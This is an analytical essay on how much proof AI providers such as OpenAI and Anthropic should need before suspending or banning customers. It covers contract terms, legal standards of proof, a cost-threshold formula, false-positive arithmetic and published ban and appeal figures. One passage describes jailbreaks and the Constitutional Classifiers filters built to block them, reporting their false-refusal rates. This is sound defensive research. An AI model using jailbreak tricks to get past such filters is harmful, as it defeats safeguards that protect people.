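# How Much Proof an AI Provider Should Need Before Cutting Off a Customer

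## How AI providers detect misuse and end a customer's access

An AI provider runs an AI model and sells or gives access to it, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT and Anthropic with Claude. Its customers are the people and organisations that hold accounts with it. Providers forbid certain uses of their models, including fraud, weapons development and sexual content involving children, and monitor accounts for signs of such use. If a provider concludes that a customer has broken the rules, it may send a warning, suspend the account (stop access for a limited time or until a review ends) or terminate it (close it with no set date of return). The provider makes this decision itself, and the customer usually sees little of the evidence.

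Providers can cut off a customer because the models stay on the providers' own computers. Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, distinguish closed-weight models, which customers reach only through a website or a programming interface, from open-weight models, whose numerical parameters anyone can download. The maker of a closed model can watch how an account behaves and revoke its access, while the maker of an open model cannot revoke access once people have copied the file.

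### Who can lose access

When a provider bans a consumer from its chatbot, it closes one account. Businesses often connect through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests to the model and receive answers. A language-learning app, for example, might pass its learners' questions to Claude and show the replies under its own brand. Those learners are end users, people who use the model through a customer's product and have no account with the provider. If the provider ends the app maker's access, all of them lose the service at once.

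Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, a business accepts responsibility "for all activity under its account", including what its end users do. On its help page about appeals, Anthropic says it ties warnings for API customers to "ongoing thresholds of violative behavior across their entire API account". It does not explain there whether a threshold is a number of violations or a share of all requests. The difference could decide whether a large app gets a warning, since even a tiny fraction of abusive users can produce many violations.

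A provider can sometimes cut off a single end user instead of the whole customer. In its Services Agreement for businesses, OpenAI reserves the right to ask a customer to suspend or close an offending end user's account, and to do so itself if the customer fails to act promptly. This works for an employee with a personal login in a company's workspace, but less well for the learner in the language app, who has no login that OpenAI could close. Learners' requests arrive under the app maker's key, and the provider may be unable to tell one learner from another unless the app maker labels each learner's requests.

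Resellers, who buy access and sell it to others, are another group. Anthropic bars resale "except as expressly approved", and OpenAI forbids customers to buy or sell API keys. There are also authorised channels. Klyman noted in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) that developers distribute their models through cloud companies such as Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure, often under custom contracts. Klyman added that it was unclear how far those contracts changed the rules on use.

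### From flag to ban

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) publicly describes how the company detects misuse and ends a user's access, focusing mainly on violence. Suppose a ChatGPT user asks about the entrances to a town hall and, two days later, asks when a certain councillor holds meetings there. The user may be writing a crime novel, organising a protest or planning an attack.

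Detection starts with automated tools. OpenAI runs user content and behaviour through classifiers (programs that sort text into categories such as threatening or harmless), reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known prohibited files. Neither of the woman's questions would look alarming alone, but OpenAI also checks for patterns that appear only across a long conversation or several separate ones.

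If the systems flag the novelist's account, trained staff review it. They read the flagged exchange, the conversation around it and any relevant behaviour over time, with limits on how much user information they may open. OpenAI says it includes this step because automated systems can pick up signals "without fully capturing intent or nuance", and in the example only intent separates the novelist from the attacker. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, give it a low priority, escalate the case for closer examination or find a violation.

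When OpenAI decides that "a bannable offense has occurred", it aims to revoke access immediately. It may also ban the same person's other accounts and try to block new ones. OpenAI also uses milder responses. Its *Why Did I Receive a Warning About My Account?* describes a warning as "a notice, not an immediate suspension", and API customers face a graded series of sanctions. In a small number of cases, OpenAI also passes information to the police.

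The provider then notifies the customer. In *Account Deactivated*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer who lost access in July 2026 described an email in which OpenAI said it had detected activity its policies did not permit and had immediately ended the organisation's access. OpenAI reviews appeals itself, "to confirm the outcome". A user banned by Anthropic can appeal by logging in and filling out a form, and the company's Safeguards team can investigate further. Members of an organisation that Anthropic has paused for "unusual activity" can request a review in the same way.

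OpenAI describes who reviews a case and what they look at, but not how sure a reviewer must be before closing an account. Review also doesn't prevent every mistake. In June 2026, OpenAI's support staff replied to rvarella in a separate forum thread, *Account Deactivated*, and confirmed that a "known issue" had led the company to deactivate some accounts incorrectly. Disclosure has still improved since 2023. Klyman reports that of the ten leading developers Stanford researchers examined that year, three disclosed how they enforced their use policies and two gave users any justification when they did so.

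### What the contracts promise

Consumers accept Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) or OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), while businesses accept Anthropic's commercial terms or OpenAI's Services Agreement. The OpenAI business wording in the table dates from May 2025, but ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, records a newer version in effect since 1 January 2026.

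| Terms | When the provider may act | Notice and reasons | Chance to put things right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, consumers | "if we believe that you have breached these Terms" | None promised: "at any time without notice" | Appeal only |
| OpenAI, consumers | "if we determine" that there is a breach, or that use "could cause risk or harm" | None promised for a breach | Appeal only |
| Anthropic, businesses | Suspension if it "reasonably believes or determines" that there is a violation; termination for material breach | Reasonable efforts at written notice of suspension; 30 days' notice of termination, with the nature of the breach | Access resumes after a cure, where one is possible; 30 days to cure before termination |
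| OpenAI, businesses (May 2025) | Suspension if the customer "violates the Agreement or OpenAI Policies"; termination for material breach | Reasonable efforts at notice before suspension, which OpenAI may skip where necessary; written notice of breach | Cooperation to restore access after a fix; 30 days to cure before termination |

Anthropic's consumer terms require only a belief. Its commercial terms require a reasonable belief, so an arbitrator could at least ask what the belief was based on. Read literally, OpenAI's business clause is stricter than both, because it depends on whether the customer actually violated the agreement. None of the four documents attaches a probability to any of these words. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use*, which cover consumers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, are somewhat stricter for OpenAI than its other consumer terms. According to ConductAtlas's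 copy of the European clause, OpenAI must reach its finding "acting reasonably and objectively" and make reasonable efforts to warn users before termination so that they can export their data.

The thirty days that businesses get before termination for breach protect them less than they appear to, because a provider can suspend an account without that wait. Neither business agreement limits how long a suspension can last, and a suspended company loses access just as a terminated one does. Anthropic can also end a business contract "for convenience" on thirty days' notice without any breach, so a customer could win a dispute over the evidence and still lose the account a month later.

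Under these terms, a mistake costs the provider little beyond the customer's business. Anthropic accepts "no liability" for what a business loses through a suspension. OpenAI's business agreement excludes lost profits and caps damages at twelve months of payments, with exceptions that include gross negligence and wilful misconduct. Consumers can recover at most what they paid in the previous twelve months from OpenAI, or the previous six months from Anthropic, or $100 if that is more. Anthropic gives no refund to subscribers it terminates for a violation, but it generally refunds the unused part of a subscription it ends for another reason.

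### Whether the terms would hold up in court

Henderson and Lemley doubt that AI companies could enforce many of their use restrictions by suing. A licence normally sets conditions on using something the licensor owns, but copyright probably does not protect a model's outputs or weights, so it is unclear what the company is licensing. The company could rely on contract law instead, but some American courts refuse to enforce contracts that forbid copying material that copyright law leaves free to copy, a doctrine known as copyright preemption. A contract also binds only those who agreed to it, so a stranger who finds a model's output online can use it freely. Federal laws against computer intrusion and breaking digital locks offer limited help. Terms that forbid customers to build competing models look weakest, since they may also conflict with antitrust law.

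When the two wrote, no model maker had sought damages or an injunction under its terms, and the only enforcement they found was account suspensions. They concede that their position leaves makers with even fewer tools against harmful use, and they want legislatures, rather than companies, to define bad uses by statute.

Most of this argument concerns what a provider could win in court, but a provider doesn't need a copyright to stop answering requests. The legal doubts therefore largely preserve the provider's power to ban customers while making the alternatives less attractive. They also mean that the provider never has to prove its case to anyone. A customer who objects must start the dispute, usually in private arbitration, and few will find that worthwhile because damages are capped so low.

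Providers' usage policies also prohibit more than providers enforce. Klyman found that 8 of 30 developers' policies forbade using the models for legal, medical or financial advice. Henderson and Lemley found that models answered such requests even when the developer's terms prohibited them. Because the rules are so broad, a provider may find a breach in many ordinary accounts. It can easily show that a customer broke a term in some cases, even when it would struggle to show that the customer intended or caused harm.

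### Grounds for a ban

AI providers end customers' access for several reasons, and the evidence differs with the reason. One reason is harmful use, such as planning violence, running scams or harassing people. Proving it usually depends on reading conversations and judging what the person wanted.

Fraud against the provider has different signs. OpenAI's help page on deactivated accounts lists evading access restrictions and improperly sharing accounts or API keys as reasons for deactivation. Under OpenAI's *Service Credit Terms*, evidence that a customer tried to sell prepaid credits can lead to immediate termination. A stolen account can look much like a fraudulent one, and OpenAI may suspend it temporarily to protect its owner.

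Records can often establish a customer's location and age. Anthropic bans accounts created from countries it does not serve. It requires consumers to be at least 18, while OpenAI accepts users from age 13 with a parent's permission. A failed age check is also easy to reverse. According to OpenAI's *My account was deactivated because I didn't verify my age in time*, the user can still complete the verification through a link.

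Providers can end a customer's access for commercial reasons, such as competition. AI Hackers, a website about AI tools, reports that in August 2025 Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access to Claude under the restrictions on competitors in Anthropic's terms.

When a provider gives no reasons, a customer may not be able to tell which of these grounds applied. In *Account Deactivated in Error*, a British developer who lost access in 2026 guessed that the cause was where his apps' users lived, which he said he could not control. Suspected harmful use is the hardest ground to prove, because the same words can come from a criminal, a novelist or a security researcher. By contrast, a provider can check a customer's location and ownership against documents.

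### What a ban costs, and the question of proof

An individual who is cut off may lose a subscription and a store of past work. The user rvarella wrote of having "years of work" in the closed account, and OpenAI's support staff pointed to a privacy portal for requesting a copy. Anthropic lets banned users export their data themselves, though it may limit what they can export, depending on the violation.

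A firm that has built a product on the model loses the product until it can move to another provider, which may require rewriting and retesting its software. *False Positive Account Deactivation* describes a ban as blocking a production workflow, a live process that the business relied on. Short notice may not help much. AI Hackers reports that Windsurf, which makes a coding tool, lost nearly all its direct capacity for Anthropic's Claude 3.x models in June 2025 with less than a week's warning, and had to ask its users to supply their own API keys.

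A developer in Kazakhstan reported in *API Organization Deactivated Without Prior Warning* that OpenAI closed his organisation's account on 30 March 2026, rejected his appeal within a day and never named a violation. Such posts give one side of a dispute, and some posters may well have done what OpenAI suspected. Readers cannot tell whether they did, and an innocent customer cannot work out what to rebut. "How can I prove that I have not done something," asked rvarella, who did not know what the accusation was. OpenAI replied that it could give no further information about the decision.

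A provider has some reason not to explain its decision in detail, since the explanation could teach a real misuser how to avoid detection. Waiting for better evidence gives a fraudster time to defraud more people and a would-be attacker time to keep planning. How probable must harmful use be before a provider may cut a customer off, and should a short suspension need less proof than a permanent ban?

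## Standards of proof and how to choose among them

A standard of proof is how probable a charge must be, on the evidence, before someone may act on it. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), a case about committing a man to a mental hospital against his will, the U.S. Supreme Court explained that a standard also divides the risk of error between the two sides. The lower the standard, the more of that risk falls on the accused rather than on everybody else. American law has names for six levels of proof, which govern police, prosecutors and parties to lawsuits. They don't govern an AI provider deciding whether to cut off a customer, but the provider could borrow any of them.

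### Six levels of proof

Mere suspicion, or a hunch, is the lowest standard and does not allow a police officer to stop a car. The Court of Appeals of Kansas (2024) repeated this rule from the Supreme Court's decision in *Navarette v. California* (2014).

A police officer can make a brief stop only with reasonable suspicion, which means being able to cite specific facts that point to a crime. The U.S. Supreme Court set this standard in *Terry v. Ohio* (1968) and said in *Kansas v. Glover* (2020) that it "falls considerably short" of 51% accuracy.

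Reasonable cause is a stronger standard. Under the New York Criminal Procedure Law's *Standards of proof; definitions of terms*, it exists when apparently reliable evidence would persuade an ordinary, sensible person that an offence was "reasonably likely" to have happened and that the accused committed it. Federal courts call roughly the same standard probable cause. New York's definition doesn't specify a numerical probability, and courts do not generally require one above 50%.

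In most civil lawsuits, the party with the burden of proof must show that its claim is more likely true than not, a standard called the preponderance of the evidence. The U.S. Supreme Court confirmed in *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025) that this is the default, and that courts depart from it only when a statute or the Constitution requires more, or in rare cases that usually involve coercive government action.

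Those exceptions mostly call for clear and convincing evidence. *Addington* made it the constitutional minimum for indefinite commitment to a mental hospital, and courts also require it before the government takes away a person's citizenship or parental rights. Some states apply it to accusations of fraud, because a false accusation can ruin a reputation. The legal economist Louis Kaplow notes in *Burden of Proof* (2012) that some people loosely equate it with a 75% probability.

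Proof beyond reasonable doubt is the standard for criminal convictions, and the Supreme Court made it a constitutional requirement in *In re Winship* (1970). Kaplow uses 95% to illustrate this standard but says people attach a wide range of numbers to it, all below 100%.

Each standard would require different evidence against the ChatGPT user who asked about the entrances to a town hall and, two days later, about a councillor's meetings there. A reviewer who merely found the questions creepy would have a hunch. Together, the two questions might support reasonable suspicion. If the user had also asked how to get a knife past the front desk, there might be reasonable cause, and a message naming the councillor as a target could raise the probability that the user was planning an attack above 50%. Clear and convincing evidence would have to include something that makes it unlikely the user was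 writing fiction, such as the user's own photographs of the building and the knife. Proof beyond reasonable doubt would probably have to come from outside the chat.

Naming a standard may change decisions less than one would hope. The court in *Addington* admitted that it knew of no studies showing whether jurors understood the differences between standards, and it suspected that states with different standards for commitment reached similar results. It still thought the choice mattered, partly because a higher standard impresses on the decision-maker how serious the decision is. A provider that adopted "clear and convincing" would have to check whether the standard changed its reviewers' decisions.

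### What the provider has to prove

A provider might have to prove up to four things: that the forbidden act happened, who did it, what that person intended, and what harm is likely to follow. The evidence can be overwhelming for one and thin for another.

The act is usually the easiest part to prove because the provider has the text of the request, though people may disagree about whether the text breaks a rule.

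Identity is harder to establish. In *Glover*, a deputy sheriff checked a pickup truck's number plate, learned that the owner's licence had been revoked, and stopped the truck on the assumption that the owner was driving. Eight of the nine justices found this reasonable. In a concurring opinion, Justice Kagan listed facts that could weaken such an inference, including a second registered owner or car-sharing markings. An API key that serves an app with thousands of end users is much more like the shared car than the pickup. *Glover* also concerned only a brief stop, which would have ended quickly if someone else had been driving.

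*Terms of (Ab)Use* (2026), an analysis of generative-AI terms of service, points out that an output depends on the company's model as well as the user's input, so nobody can say for certain that the user alone produced an offending output. This matters most when the provider's evidence is an output the customer never asked for.

The two town-hall questions leave intent unclear, and the likelihood of future harm is a prediction. In *Addington*, the justices contrasted whether the accused committed the act, which a criminal court decides, with whether a person is mentally ill and likely to be dangerous. They seriously doubted that a state could ever prove the latter beyond a reasonable doubt.

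Courts sometimes act on a prediction before anyone has proved it. According to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026), a California judge ordered OpenAI in April to keep a man's account locked for about three weeks, until a hearing on 6 May, when the court was to decide on a longer order. His former girlfriend had sued, saying she was in immediate danger and that he would use ChatGPT to plan threats.

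A provider doesn't need to prove all four claims for every ban. If a customer has opened an account from a country the provider does not serve, proof of that act is enough. A ban for planning violence requires all four, and the chance that all are true can be much lower than the chance that each one is. Allen and Stein, in *Evidence, Probability, and the Burden of Proof* (2013), give the example of a plaintiff who must prove that a contract existed and that the defendant broke it. If each claim is 70% likely and the two are independent, the chance that both are true is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%, and the plaintiff loses under a strict reading of "more likely than not". With four independent claims at 80% each, the chance falls to 41%. Lawyers call this the conjunction paradox, because most people would say that the plaintiff had proved the case.

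Cheng (2013), in *Reconceptualizing the Burden of Proof*, avoids the paradox by treating the standard as a ratio between the probabilities of rival accounts instead of an absolute 50% threshold. A reviewer following Cheng would ask whether "this person is planning an attack" explains the conversation better than "this person is writing a thriller". This works well when there is an obvious innocent explanation, but less well when the customer has had no chance to offer one.

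*Right-to-Act* (2026) proposes a stricter approach. In its case study, an online platform's AI recommends disabling an account because of repeated automated flags, a resemblance to known malicious patterns, a high confidence score and earlier suspicious activity. If the platform combines these signals into one risk score, strong signals can make up for weak ones. Under the proposed protocol, every required condition must hold separately, and if one fails, the system defers the decision, escalates it or asks for more information. This might help because a thief using a stolen key could produce all four signals, so even a very high score would leave open whether the account's owner had done anything wrong.

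### When a ban costs less than leaving the account open

A provider can decide how probable misuse should be before it acts by comparing the harms of the two possible mistakes. Let W be the harm done by cutting off an innocent customer, M the harm a misuser would do, and d the share of M that the cut-off prevents. Let p be the probability that the customer is a misuser.

If the provider leaves the account open, the expected cost is pM. If it terminates the account, an innocent customer loses W with probability 1 − p, and a misuser still does the part of the harm that the ban fails to prevent. The expected cost is then (1 − p)W + p(1 − d)M. Termination is cheaper when

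(1 − p)W + p(1 − d)M < pM,

which simplifies to

p > W/(W + dM).

The right-hand side is the threshold probability. Only the relative size of W and M matters, so W can be set to 1.

| Cost of a wrongful ban (W) | Harm by a misuser (M) | Share prevented (d) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1 | 10% |
| 1 | 9 | 0.2 | 36% |
| 1 | 9,999 | 1 | 0.01% |
| 1 | 9,999 | 0.2 | 0.05% |

The first two rows differ only in how easily the misuser can switch to another provider. If a banned scammer can do 80% of the same damage with a competitor's model, the ban prevents less harm, so the provider needs stronger evidence to justify the risk of banning an innocent customer.

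The formula also shows how much harm each legal standard assumes a wrongful ban does. A 50% standard is right when a wrongful ban does as much harm as a justified ban prevents. A 75% standard is right when it does three times as much, and a 95% standard when it does nineteen times as much. Kaplow finds much the same structure in decisions that regulate future conduct, such as granting licences or approving drugs, and says that the best threshold there "could be anything". An examiner should be surer of a driver who will carry hazardous substances than of an ordinary motorist. Doctors reason this way too, reserving dangerous treatments for patients who almost certainly need them and giving vitamins on slight evidence.

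For a business customer, W in the formula should include what the end users lose, which may be far more than the subscription. The formula's p must be the probability that the customer is the kind of misuser who would do M, which is lower than the probability that the flagged conversation broke a rule.

### Does catastrophic harm justify acting on slight suspicion?

The third row of the table supports a simple argument. Some misuse, such as getting help to release a pathogen, could kill a great many people, while a wrongful ban makes one customer lose some work or money. A provider should choose the action with the lower expected harm, and a ban would prevent much of the harm from misuse. The provider should therefore ban a customer even if the chance of such misuse is one in 10,000.

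Taken literally, this standard would ban almost everyone whose account is flagged, because a reviewer who has just read a worrying exchange about viruses can rarely be 99.99% sure that the person is harmless. At that threshold, the provider would also accept wrongly banning 9,999 people, many of them biologists and students, for each misuser it stopped.

One reply is that nobody can estimate such small probabilities. A reviewer cannot tell a chance of one in 10,000 from one in a million, yet the ban is justified only in the first case. The estimate of M is just as uncertain. Suppose that only one in a thousand people who want to release a pathogen could do it with the model's help. The average harm per misuser then falls from 9,999 to about 10, and the threshold rises from 0.01% to 9%, a roughly 900-fold increase from changing one assumption about the attackers' ability. The provider should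 therefore not trust 0.01% as a working rule, although the true threshold may still be low.

The threshold stays low even though bans prevent only part of the harm. If a ban stops just a fifth of the expected harm, the threshold is still only 0.05%. For the threshold to reach 10%, the ban would have to prevent less than a thousandth of the harm, which is plausible only if the misuser can get nearly the same help elsewhere, for instance from an equally capable model that anyone can download.

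The best reply is that the formula compares a ban only with doing nothing, while a provider usually has milder options. Suppose it could refuse a customer's requests about pathogens while a specialist reviews the account, and that this would impose a loss of 0.05 on an innocent customer and prevent 99% of the harm. A full ban would add only the prevention of the remaining 1%, so it would beat the milder measure only when p exceeds about 0.94%, roughly ninety times the original threshold. If the milder measure prevented as much harm as the ban, the ban would never be worthwhile. The argument therefore gives good reason to act on slight suspicion, but rarely a reason to terminate the account. It is strongest where no milder measure would work, for example if a customer keeps finding ways around the refusals.

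### Kaplow's case for looking at behaviour

In the formula, the number of misusers is fixed and the provider only separates them from innocent customers. Kaplow mainly argues that a standard of proof also changes what people do. A lower standard deters some harmful acts because people expect to be punished for them more often, but it also discourages some innocent ones because people fear being punished by mistake.

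A person's expected penalty is the chance that someone notices the act, times the chance of an adverse decision, times the size of the penalty. Suppose that losing an account is a penalty of 100 for any customer. Under a lax standard, a fraudster has a 50% chance of losing it and a security researcher, whose questions look similar, has a 5% chance, so their expected penalties are 50 and 5. Under a stricter standard, the chances fall to 30% and 1%, and the expected penalties to 30 and 1. The change brings back researchers who gain between 1 and 5 from using the model, and fraudsters who gain between 30 and 50. To judge the change, the provider would need to know how many people are in each group and how much good or harm they do. It can learn very little about that from the probability that the customer now under review is guilty.

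A stricter standard of proof may even increase the number of innocent people punished, since more of them will take up the activity and come under review. Kaplow also warns against judging a system by its ratio of correct to mistaken punishments. If a rule deterred every wrongdoer, only innocent people would be left to punish, so the ratio would be zero even if mistakes were very rare.

An account ban removes a particular customer and warns others. Kaplow treats revoking a driving licence as a similar mixed case, in which the best standard balances the effects on future conduct against deterrence and chilling. The balance probably varies a lot among an AI provider's customers. A fraudster with many stolen cards can open another account, so a ban does little to stop or deter him. A company that has built its product on the model has a great deal to lose, and may drop legitimate security or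 medical features to avoid risking a ban. If so, lowering the standard could chill legitimate use more than it deters abuse. Customers also have to know the standard for it to deter or reassure them, and providers do not publish theirs.

Kaplow (2024) later restated these rules in terms of likelihood ratios, which measure how much more probable the evidence would be if the act were harmful than if it were innocent. The threshold formula can also be written as a likelihood ratio. If one in a hundred accounts under review belongs to a misuser and the threshold is 10%, the evidence must be at least eleven times as likely if the customer is a misuser as if the customer is innocent.

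Allen and Stein object that no court could collect the information Kaplow's approach needs, and they call its cost "essentially, infinite". They also say he lumps together accidents, broken contracts and crimes, and that judges and juries should keep deciding whose story makes the most sense. Kaplow concedes that the data are not readily available. An AI provider is somewhat better placed than a court because it handles many similar cases and could measure how many customers leave or change their behaviour after a rule changes. It would still have little idea how many crimes it had prevented.

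### Four positions on the standard

Providers' contracts mostly leave the standard to the provider. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI · Usage Policies* quotes similar terms under which Google may suspend or terminate access to its generative AI services for policy violations, and Pinterest may close an account "for any other reason". There is a reasonable case for discretion. OpenAI keeps flexible criteria for reporting users to the police because someone planning an attack may never mention the target, the means and the timing in a chat. The Supreme Court has also said that reasonable suspicion cannot be reduced to "a neat set of legal rules".

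Without a standard of proof, no one can show that a decision was wrong. Two reviewers could treat the same conversation differently and both comply with company policy. *Terms of (Ab)Use* criticizes terms that leave users unsure whether an algorithm alone decides or whether they can contest the result. *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough* (2026) includes rules for classifying contract clauses, one of which labels a clause substantively unfair if it lets a provider end access at any time or at its sole discretion. That is a research label, not a court ruling. A provider could stay flexible about which facts count and still state how sure a reviewer must be.

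Others would set a low bar only for the gravest harms. Kaplow comes closest to defending this. He favours a low threshold where harmful acts do extreme damage and are easy to deter, and where there is little beneficial activity to chill. Questions about dangerous pathogens may meet the first condition but not the last, because vaccine researchers ask them too. The provider also often learns that a case is grave from the same ambiguous conversation that made it suspicious, so a system that mistakes a student's question for bioweapons work would also lower the proof needed to ban the student. Courts tend to demand stronger evidence for graver accusations, because a false one does more damage to the accused. A low bar is easier to defend if the provider first establishes, on better evidence, that the request was for something catastrophic, and accepts weaker evidence only about what the customer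 meant to do with it.

"More likely than not" has the most official support as a default. In *E.M.D. Sales*, the U.S. Supreme Court endorsed it for ordinary civil cases because it lets both sides share the risk of error roughly equally. Kaplow quotes the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner, who justifies this by saying that in a typical civil trial there is no basis for thinking that one kind of mistake is worse than the other. A dispute between a provider and a customer is a civil matter, so the standard seems to fit.

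Kaplow replies that the harm from a wrongful ban (W) and the harm from missed misuse (M) would be equal only by coincidence. Suppose W is 1, M is 9 and a ban would prevent all the harm from misuse. Under the more-likely-than-not rule, a provider that is 40% sure of misuse would leave the account open, with an expected harm of 3.6, even though a ban would reduce that to 0.6. For a petty violation with an M of 0.2, the rule would allow a ban at 51% when the threshold should be 83%. Unlike a judge, who hears both sides first, a provider may also reach 51% before the customer knows about the accusation.

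The case for a high standard of proof starts with how much customers depend on their AI provider. According to *The Law of Stop* (2026), a paper about the power to halt AI systems, banks, hospitals and airlines rely on their AI provider more completely than any earlier business of this kind relied on a manufacturer. The paper does not propose a standard of proof for bans, but its point naturally supports a high one. If losing access can shut down a hospital's booking system, that loss starts to resemble the severe losses for which courts require clear and convincing evidence.

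*E.M.D. Sales* makes that comparison difficult. Workers suing over unpaid overtime argued for a higher standard because their rights served the public interest, their employer held much of the evidence and they might be poor. All nine justices rejected the argument, noting that the same things are true of discrimination cases, where the ordinary standard applies. The heightened standards in *Addington* and the citizenship cases restrain governments, while an AI provider is a private company whose customers can often go to a competitor.

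That settles only what American courts would require. A provider deciding what it ought to do should still count the customer's dependence as part of W. If a wrongful ban would do 100 units of harm to a hospital and its patients instead of 1, the threshold is 92% when the harm a ban would prevent is 9, but still only 1% when that harm is 9,999. A hobbyist who can switch to another chatbot in an afternoon does not have a comparable claim to a high standard of proof.

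## False positives and what the published ban figures show

To apply the threshold formula, a provider has to estimate the probability that a particular account is being misused. The detector's accuracy is a poor estimate of that probability, because even a very accurate detector can flag mostly innocent customers.

### Why an accurate detector can be mostly wrong

Suppose a provider has a million accounts, of which 100 belong to misusers. Its detector flags 99% of the misusers and 0.1% of the innocent customers. It catches 99 misusers but also flags about 1,000 of the 999,900 innocent customers. The detector's precision, the share of flagged accounts that belong to misusers, is 99 out of 1,099, or about 9%.

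A false-positive rate of 0.1% means that the detector flags one in a thousand innocent customers. The chance that a given flag is wrong is much higher, 91% in this example, because it also depends on the base rate, the share of all accounts that really are misused. In terms of Kaplow's likelihood ratios, the detector is 990 times as likely to flag a misuser as an innocent customer, but there are 9,999 innocent customers for every misuser.

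With the same detector, precision depends heavily on how common misuse is:

| Misusers per million accounts | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 100 | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 990 | 999 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 9,900 | 990 | 91% |

A provider may not know which row of the table applies to it. Its staff could read a random sample of accounts to estimate the base rate, but if one account in 10,000 is misused, a sample of 10,000 would contain one misuser on average and often none. The base rate also varies by kind of misuse. Spam is presumably far more common than attempts to make a pathogen, so a flag for spam could be right most of the time while an equally accurate flag for bioweapons work was nearly always wrong.

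Running more classifiers produces more false flags. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) says the company can run several at once, each a version of Claude that looks for one kind of violation. Ten classifiers that each flagged a different 0.1% of innocent customers would together flag 1% of them, or about 10,000 people in the example.

### What human review adds

If a person reviews every flag from the single detector and upholds 95% of the true flags and 5% of the false ones, 94 misusers and 50 innocent customers remain, and precision rises to about 65%. That would meet the "more likely than not" standard, but not "clear and convincing evidence" if the latter requires 75%. A third check as good as the human review would raise precision to 97%.

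These gains depend on the checks making unrelated mistakes. A detector might flag a biology student because the student's questions resemble weapons research, and the same resemblance may mislead a reviewer who reads them. If reviewers upheld half of the false flags instead of 5%, about 500 innocent customers would still be flagged and precision would be only 16%. Evidence from outside the conversation, such as proof that the student attends a university, is less likely to mislead the reviewer in the same way.

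A mistaken warning can also lead to a harsher sanction the next time a customer is wrongly flagged. OpenAI considers past or repeat violations when it chooses a sanction, according to its *Transparency & content moderation* (2026). The second false flag will look like a repeat offence, and the same harmless habit may well have caused both.

### Published error rates

The best public numbers concern classifiers that block an answer, which is much milder than closing an account. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes filters for Claude meant to stop jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into giving help it should refuse. The researchers ran the filters on 5,000 random conversations from free and paying Claude.ai users. Refusals rose by about 19 conversations, or 0.38% of the sample. Some of those refusals may have been correct, so 0.38% is an upper limit on the added false positives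 in that sample.

The researchers also set limits on false positives in advance, then chose the combinations of thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits. On WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, the filters could wrongly refuse at most an extra 0.5% of exchanges with several turns, and at most 5% of single questions. On OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that sound harmful, the limit was an extra 5%. A provider can therefore partly choose its detector's false-positive rate, and could reduce wrongful flags if it accepted missing more misuse.

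Even a low rate of wrongful blocks per conversation can add up to a high risk for a customer over a year. If a filter wrongly stopped 0.38% of conversations at random, someone who had 200 conversations a year would have a 53% chance of at least one wrongful block. A provider that banned people after a single block would therefore wrongly ban about half of such customers each year. Requiring several blocks would protect most of them, but not a chemist whose everyday questions repeatedly set off the filter.

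*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) compares three newer versions of the system with one from the previous generation. In the newer version meant for everyday use, a probe that needs little compute screens each exchange first, and a group of slower classifiers forms the second stage. The researchers measured refusals on live traffic in the first week after release. To separate real attackers from ordinary users when counting attempted jailbreaks, they counted only people who had more than 5% of their queries refused. An ordinary user refused only by chance would almost never reach that level.

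None of these numbers gives the precision of account bans, which is the share of closed accounts that really belonged to misusers. A provider would have to determine that share and then publish it.

### Anthropic's ban figures

Anthropic (2025) reported on its Transparency Hub, a set of web pages about its safety practices, that it banned 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024. In July, Anthropic (2026) reported more than ten times as many for the first half of 2026. The reversal rate in the table is the share of appeals that ended with the ban overturned.

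| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Reversals | Reversal rate | Reversals per 1,000 bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 1.4 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 1.4 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 1.2 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 3.7 |

Between the last two periods, bans and appeals each rose almost eightfold, while reversals rose about 25-fold. Anthropic does not explain why. Its detectors may have made more mistakes, or its reviewers may have become more willing to admit them. A single faulty rule could also account for most of the change. At the earlier reversal rate of 3.3%, the 398,000 appeals would have led to about 13,000 reversals, about 29,000 fewer than there were. That difference is a large number of people, but only about 0.25%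 of the accounts banned in the period.

The meaning of a ban may also have changed. In August 2025, Anthropic's description of its enforcement mentioned only its Usage Policy. By January 2026, it had added breaches of its consumer and commercial terms and of its rules on supported countries. The totals may therefore mix people who logged in from an unsupported country with people suspected of fraud or more serious violations. The figures for late 2025 were already published with the new wording, so it doesn't explain the jump in 2026.

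### Why the reversal rate is not a false-positive rate

Anthropic's 10.6% reversal rate is neither the share of its bans that were wrong nor its false-positive rate, which is the share of all innocent customers that it banned. Calculating the false-positive rate would require the number of innocent customers, which Anthropic's figures don't include.

Anthropic received about 3.5 appeals for every 100 bans in early 2026. Many of the accounts with no appeal probably belonged to people who register accounts in bulk for spam or resale and open new ones when banned, though Anthropic gives no breakdown. Each fake account adds a ban without adding an appeal, so banning more of them would lower the number of reversals per ban even if the company judged real customers no more accurately. Some innocent people don't appeal either, because they had little to lose or expect an appeal to achieve nothing.

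The figures for early 2026 are consistent with very different numbers of wrongful bans. If every wrongly banned person appealed and won, there were 42,000 wrongful bans, or 0.37% of the total. If the people who appealed were typical of everyone banned, there were about 1.2 million. Neither assumption is believable. If half of the wrongly banned people appealed and reviewers overturned half of those bans, there were 168,000, or about 1.5% of the total, but both of those rates are guesses.

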